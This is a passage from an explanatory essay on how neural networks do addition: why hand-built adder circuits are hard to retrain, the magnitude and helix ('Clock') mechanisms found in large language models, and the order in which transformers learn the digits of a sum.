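Lehmann measured how fragile the networks were, but the reasons are partly inferred. The carry test in the adder based on Cho and colleagues' design shows how a sharp threshold can block training. Training adjusts a weight according to how small changes in it affect the loss. The carry test's output changes only while t, the previous pair's sum minus the digit just written, is between 4 and 5, so it is flat at every value that t takes in a working adder. For example, moving t from 9 to 9.1 leaves the carry at exactly 1. The test for subtracting 10 is also flat at those values. The carry head affects the answer only through t, so it would receive no training signal.

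The attention shares are nearly as flat. With M at 4.15, the value the ten-token example needs, a token with the wrong label gets at most about 1/4,000 of a matching token's share. A small change in its score therefore barely affects the answer, even if a new task requires the head to attend to that token.

Large weights can cause the opposite problem. Training signals pass backwards through the network, and each weight multiplies them. Some weights in Astra's Breakout network are as large as 1,000, so any signal that gets through could become far too strong and change the first layer too much. Lehmann saw both failures when he took networks that Astra had designed, replaced their weights with random ones, and trained them from scratch. Many had no gradient at the start, and others diverged. After training, these designs solved 1% of the hidden levels, compared with 89% with Astra's own weights.

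Such tiny amounts of noise may have done damage because the fixed network runs one of its layers 128 times for every move. If each pass increased an error by 10%, the error would be about 200,000 times larger after 128 passes. The noise also turned exact zeros into small connections that should not exist, and Lehmann found that this caused most of the damage at the lowest noise level.

A one-layer adder has no such loop and should tolerate much larger errors. For example, if every other weight stayed the same, the pair head's value weight of 3 could be off by almost 1% before a column that adds up to 10 came too close to the threshold. Lehmann's noise figures therefore don't apply directly to hand-built adders, although the missing training signal would still be a problem.

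Quirke and colleagues copied an addition circuit whose weights had been learned through many small updates, which may make it better suited to further training. Most of its nodes stayed in use in the mixed model, although their weights had to be free to change.

### How large language models add

Large language models seem to add differently from a small verified circuit, which limits what the circuit can teach us about them. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the internal mechanisms of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to the summary in *Shattered Compositionality* (Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues, 2026), it found two complementary mechanisms for addition. One represents the approximate size of the answer, and the other computes its units digit.

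For 47+35, the first mechanism might place the answer between 78 and 87, while the second gives a final digit of 2. Only 82 fits both. The two mechanisms can run in parallel, and neither has to carry a digit from the units to the tens.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe a method based on angles. In the three language models they studied, a number is represented as a point on a helix. One part of the representation grows steadily with the number a, and the others go round in circles:

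cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T)

T is the period, the amount a must increase to complete one turn. On a circle with a period of 10, each step of 1 is 36 degrees, so 7 is at 252 degrees and 8 is at 288. Adding the angles gives 540 degrees, or one full turn plus 180, which is the position of 5, the units digit of 15. A full turn ends where it began, so this circle can't show the tens digit, which has to come from longer periods and the part that grows steadily.

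Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm. In one of their models, MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27, with help from a few attention heads, turn that helix into scores for the answer. At some layers, a helix with nine parameters matched the model's internal activity better than a general statistical summary with 27 dimensions.

Large models may still have something like a carry. *Close enough?* (2026) describes work by Wen and colleagues on sums of about ten digits, where wrong answers tend to be off by one. They attribute these errors to noise that pushes an internal carry signal across the boundary between two digits. A signal that can drift like this is quite different from the three separate carry states in the small addition models.

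The way a model splits numbers into tokens also affects the method it learns. According to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), the tokenizer determines whether models trained only on addition develop periodic representations like these circles. When a whole number fits into one token, several strategies are possible, and the training algorithm influences which representation appears. Quirke and colleagues gave every digit its own token, so their circuit's column-by-column method may depend heavily on that choice. Verifying their circuit is therefore weak evidence about how a language model with larger tokens adds.

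### Which digits models learn first

Transformers also learn the digits of a sum in a different order from the school method. Zhao and colleagues trained transformers with about 10 million parameters to add four numbers of up to three digits each. The models learned the highest digit of the answer first and worked down to the units, even when they had to write the units first, the order in which people calculate. Larger models with up to 100 million parameters showed the same pattern, as did a pretrained language model with a billion.

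Zhao and colleagues think the models start with whatever is easiest to predict from the input. If one of the four numbers ends in 7, the total is still equally likely to end in any digit, because the other three numbers are random. They proved that no single input digit gives any information about the lower three digits of the total. But a large hundreds digit does make a large thousands digit in the total more likely, so the models can learn something from it.

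Knowing the carries makes the lower digits easier to predict, most clearly when adding two numbers. For example, if a column contains a 1 and produces a carry, its answer digit can only be 0 or 1. Learning the highest digit gives a model information about the carry from the column below, which helps it learn that column's digit.

To test this explanation, Zhao and colleagues replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random digit from 0 to 3. The models then failed to learn any of the lower digits. Random digits might have disrupted training in other ways, so the researchers also left the correct digit in place but did not train the model to predict it. The error rate for each lower digit stayed near 90%, no better than guessing.

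Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, found a different learning order. Their one-layer model, which added two five-digit numbers, learned the units digit fastest because that digit needs no carry. The number of inputs may explain the difference. Two units digits form only 100 combinations, but the four in Zhao and colleagues' task form 10,000, which makes the units much harder to learn.

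Qiu and colleagues' model learned simple steps before harder ones, which they compare to the way people learn. But it did not learn to work from right to left. It learned each answer digit independently, and each attention head concentrated on only three neighbouring digits, too few to follow a long chain of carries.
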